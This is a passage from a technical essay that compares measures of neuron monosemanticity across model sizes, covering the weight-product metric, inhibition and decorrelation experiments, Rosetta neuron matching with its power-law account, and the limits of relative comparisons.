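Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, challenged the claim about size using a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had taken from toy models. The measure multiplies a neuron's bias b by the norm of its input weight vector w, so it can be calculated without running the model on any inputs.

The idea is easiest to see with n features spaced evenly around a circle, only one of which is present at a time. A neuron that should fire for one feature has to stay silent for its neighbours. As n grows, the neighbours get closer, so the neuron needs larger weights and a more negative offset to tell them apart. Yan and colleagues give the product as

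b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1),

which is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −6.5 for twelve. They read a lower product as a sign of more superposition, and so of less monosemanticity.

Gurnee and colleagues had already calculated the product for Pythia. On their figures, the 410-million-parameter model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. Yan and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-2 models. The two largest scored higher than the medium one, while GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, scored lower than all three. Yan and colleagues concluded from both sets of results that there was no clear relation between monosemanticity and model size. They also warned that comparisons between models may be unreliable because the models differ in training data and methods.

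The product has other problems as a measure of monosemanticity. It measures how crowded the neuron's inputs are rather than how many meanings the neuron has. In the circle example, the neuron fires for exactly one feature, however many there are, because its negative offset keeps the others from activating it. The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's weights and offset and halving its output weights leaves the model's output unchanged but multiplies the product by four.

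The activation score and the weight product can even rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose a feature x takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, and compare two neurons that respond to nothing else:

| Neuron | Score φ when x = 1 | Offset × weight length |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 3 | 0 |
| max(0, 10x − 9) | 29 | −90 |

The second neuron looks more monosemantic by the activation score because it fires on only a tenth of inputs. Firing this rarely requires a large negative offset, which makes the neuron look less monosemantic by the weight product. The Pythia results from Wang's group and Gurnee's group could therefore both be correct even though they lead to different conclusions.

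### Inhibiting or encouraging monosemanticity

Wang's and Yan's groups also drew opposite practical conclusions. Wang and colleagues tried to improve models by inhibiting the neurons with the highest scores. Replacing an activation z with its mean gives training no way to adjust the neuron. Adding a constant to bring z down to the mean is worse, because training then pushes z further up to undo the reduction. They therefore used −z plus a constant, so that undoing the reduction lowers z.

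The gains were small. BERT's average on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after the researchers tuned the settings. The largest of three image classifiers stayed at 85.1% without tuning. Adding a constant also raised BERT's average, to 79.8, even though this method made neurons in an image classifier more monosemantic by the researchers' own measure. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing neurons during training, regardless of whether this makes them more or less monosemantic.

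In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues penalised high scores while training Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by about 2% on average, in relative terms, when the models saw no worked examples. On one of these tests, ARC-Challenge, the models scored between 17% and 23%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four answers. On the easier questions from the same source, the penalty made results worse in five of six comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps with easy questions and hinders harder ones, but the ARC-Challenge scores are so close to guessing that they are weak evidence for this.

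Yan and colleagues argued for encouraging monosemanticity, based on changes within individual models. They studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. In three GPT-2 models it raised the weight product in early layers, though the product declined in later ones. Llama models have no offsets, so for Llama 2 they instead measured decorrelation, defined as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs. Decorrelation also rose. They then added a penalty for correlated activations to the training and reported that the model followed preferences better.

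Like the capacity formula from toy models, decorrelation stays the same under a rotation that mixes features between neurons.

One intervention pulls a neuron's unusual activations towards its average, and the other pushes the activations for different inputs apart. These are not opposites, although both groups describe them that way. A researcher could do both to the same model, and both might help. Researchers disagree about whether monosemanticity is good for performance, and these experiments do not resolve this because neither group showed that its method changed how many things a neuron responds to.

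### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid and colleagues started from neurons that appear in more than one independently trained model, which they call Rosetta neurons. A neuron dominated by one real feature of the data should recur across models, unlike one that responds to an arbitrary mixture. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of language models of similar size and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

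The number of matched neurons grew as a power law, c × N^α, where N is the number of neurons in a model. The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7, both for language models with up to 30 billion parameters and for vision models with up to 5 billion. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the number of neurons produces 52% more matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by 24%. The curves fit the data very closely, although some were fitted to only three points.

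Larger models often differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size. To separate the two, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that were trained on the same amount of the same data and differed only in their random starting points. In the smallest pair, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) matched. In the largest, 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) did. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to the power 0.68.

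Some neurons will match by chance, but before training the same two pairs had only 51 and 106 matches. Shuffling one model's activations so that they no longer lined up with the other's inputs left roughly 20 to 100 matches. Neither baseline grew steadily with size. The vision model DINOv3 was an exception to the pattern and showed no clear trend, perhaps because its training constrains its intermediate layers in an unusual way.

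To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues treat a network as dividing a limited budget among features. They rank the features by importance, with the feature of rank r worth r^−β for some β above 1. Let s_r be the strength of feature r in its best neuron, relative to everything else in that neuron. The network chooses the values of s_r that maximise

Σ r^−β log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

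where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a very mixed feature helps more than perfecting a clean one. At the best allocation, a little more budget would be equally valuable for every feature that gets any, which gives

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Adding up the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If neurons match when s_r is above a fixed threshold, the number of matches grows at the same rate. An exponent of 0.5 corresponds to β = 2.

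Because β is not measured independently, the model can fit any exponent below 1. More usefully, it predicts that matched neurons should become cleaner as models grow, while the remaining neurons become more mixed.

### Testing the prediction

Dravid and colleagues used several measures of selectivity. For language models, they compared a neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary and calculated the kurtosis of the similarities, which is high if the neuron strongly promotes a few tokens. For vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each neuron's top 20 images shared one feature. They also used a measure that works for both kinds of model, the kurtosis of a neuron's weighted sums before the activation function.

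Matched neurons became more selective on every measure as models grew larger. Unmatched neurons still scored near zero in larger language models, and GPT-5.4 labeled fewer of them monosemantic in larger vision models. Dravid and colleagues treat these measures as proxies and claim only a relative trend between the two groups.

None of the measures counts how many meanings a neuron has. For example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a neuron that promotes only "cat" and "car" would have an excess kurtosis of about 25,000, compared with about 500 for one that promotes 100 French words. But other evidence suggests that some matched neurons are selective. A matched neuron for JavaScript picked out JavaScript from a collection of code in six languages with an F1 of 0.98. An unmatched neuron whose top examples also looked like JavaScript scored 0.09.

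Selection could explain part of the trend. Suppose selectivity followed the same bell curve in models of every size, and matching picked out the most selective neurons. The top 17% would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 5% about 2.0. Matched neurons would therefore seem to become more selective only because they were a smaller share of the total. Selection alone does not explain the results in the vision models, however, because it would also slightly raise the average for unmatched neurons, and that average fell.

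### Two populations in one average

If the two populations diverge, an average over all neurons is misleading. The figures below are invented, except for the matched shares, which come from the smallest and largest Pythia pairs.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons that are matched | 17% | 5% |
| Matched neurons judged monosemantic | 60% | 80% |
| Other neurons judged monosemantic | 30% | 25% |
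| All neurons judged monosemantic | 35% | 28% |

Someone who sampled neurons at random would see only the last row and conclude that monosemanticity declines with size. The overall share would fall even if both groups improved. If 31% of the large model's other neurons were judged monosemantic, the total would be 33%, still below the small model's 35%. But the number of monosemantic neurons would rise from about 1,100 to well over 27,000, because the large model has 32 times as many neurons.

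This removes most of the conflict between the findings of Wang and colleagues and those of Dravid and colleagues. A random sample of 1,000 neurons from a large model consists mostly of unmatched neurons, so the average can fall even as the matched minority grows and becomes more selective. This also fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that larger models on average need fewer neurons to represent a given feature. Their study searched for the best neurons for particular features, so it provides little evidence about the typical neuron.

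Dravid and colleagues found that ablating the 2,672 matched neurons in a small Pythia model made its predictions much worse than ablating the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. A model trained without monosemantic neurons from the start could learn to manage in another way, so this result does not necessarily count against inhibiting them.

### What a relative comparison can establish

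Dravid and colleagues compared two groups of neurons within the same model using the same measure, so they did not need to know how many neurons are monosemantic. A standard that was too strict or too lax would often affect both groups alike, which is why the gap between them held steady when the researchers showed GPT-5.4 more images. They also compared the number of matches with a chance baseline and tested a prediction about selectivity that could have failed. An absolute figure such as "28% of neurons are monosemantic" has none of these safeguards.

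Dravid and colleagues used the baselines to check the number of matches but not their selectivity. It would help to measure the selectivity of chance matches too, or to compare matched neurons with an equally small group chosen another way.

A harder problem is that a measure's errors may change with model size. One suggested reason why SoLU's advantage shrank in 64-layer models is that people could not recognise the larger models' more sophisticated concepts in two minutes. GPT-5.4 could have the same difficulty with vision models. When a measure compares neurons with output tokens, a neuron in an early layer could have one clear meaning and still score near zero, because it may affect the output only through many later layers. This may be more common in deeper models. Similarly, the reported gap between language and vision neurons may arise because a measure suits one kind of data better.

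Comparing two groups of neurons within a model removes an error in the measure only if the error affects both groups equally. If matched neurons tend to represent things that are easy to name, such as JavaScript, and unmatched neurons increasingly represent things that are not, the measured gap between the groups could widen without any change in the number of meanings. Using several measures helps if they fail in different ways, but two of the three used here favour neurons with a few extreme values, and matching by correlation may do the same. A more direct check would be to train toy networks of different sizes on known features and see whether a measure's errors grow with network size. Dravid and colleagues' simulation does not do this, because they built the predicted allocation of features into it instead of letting a network learn one.
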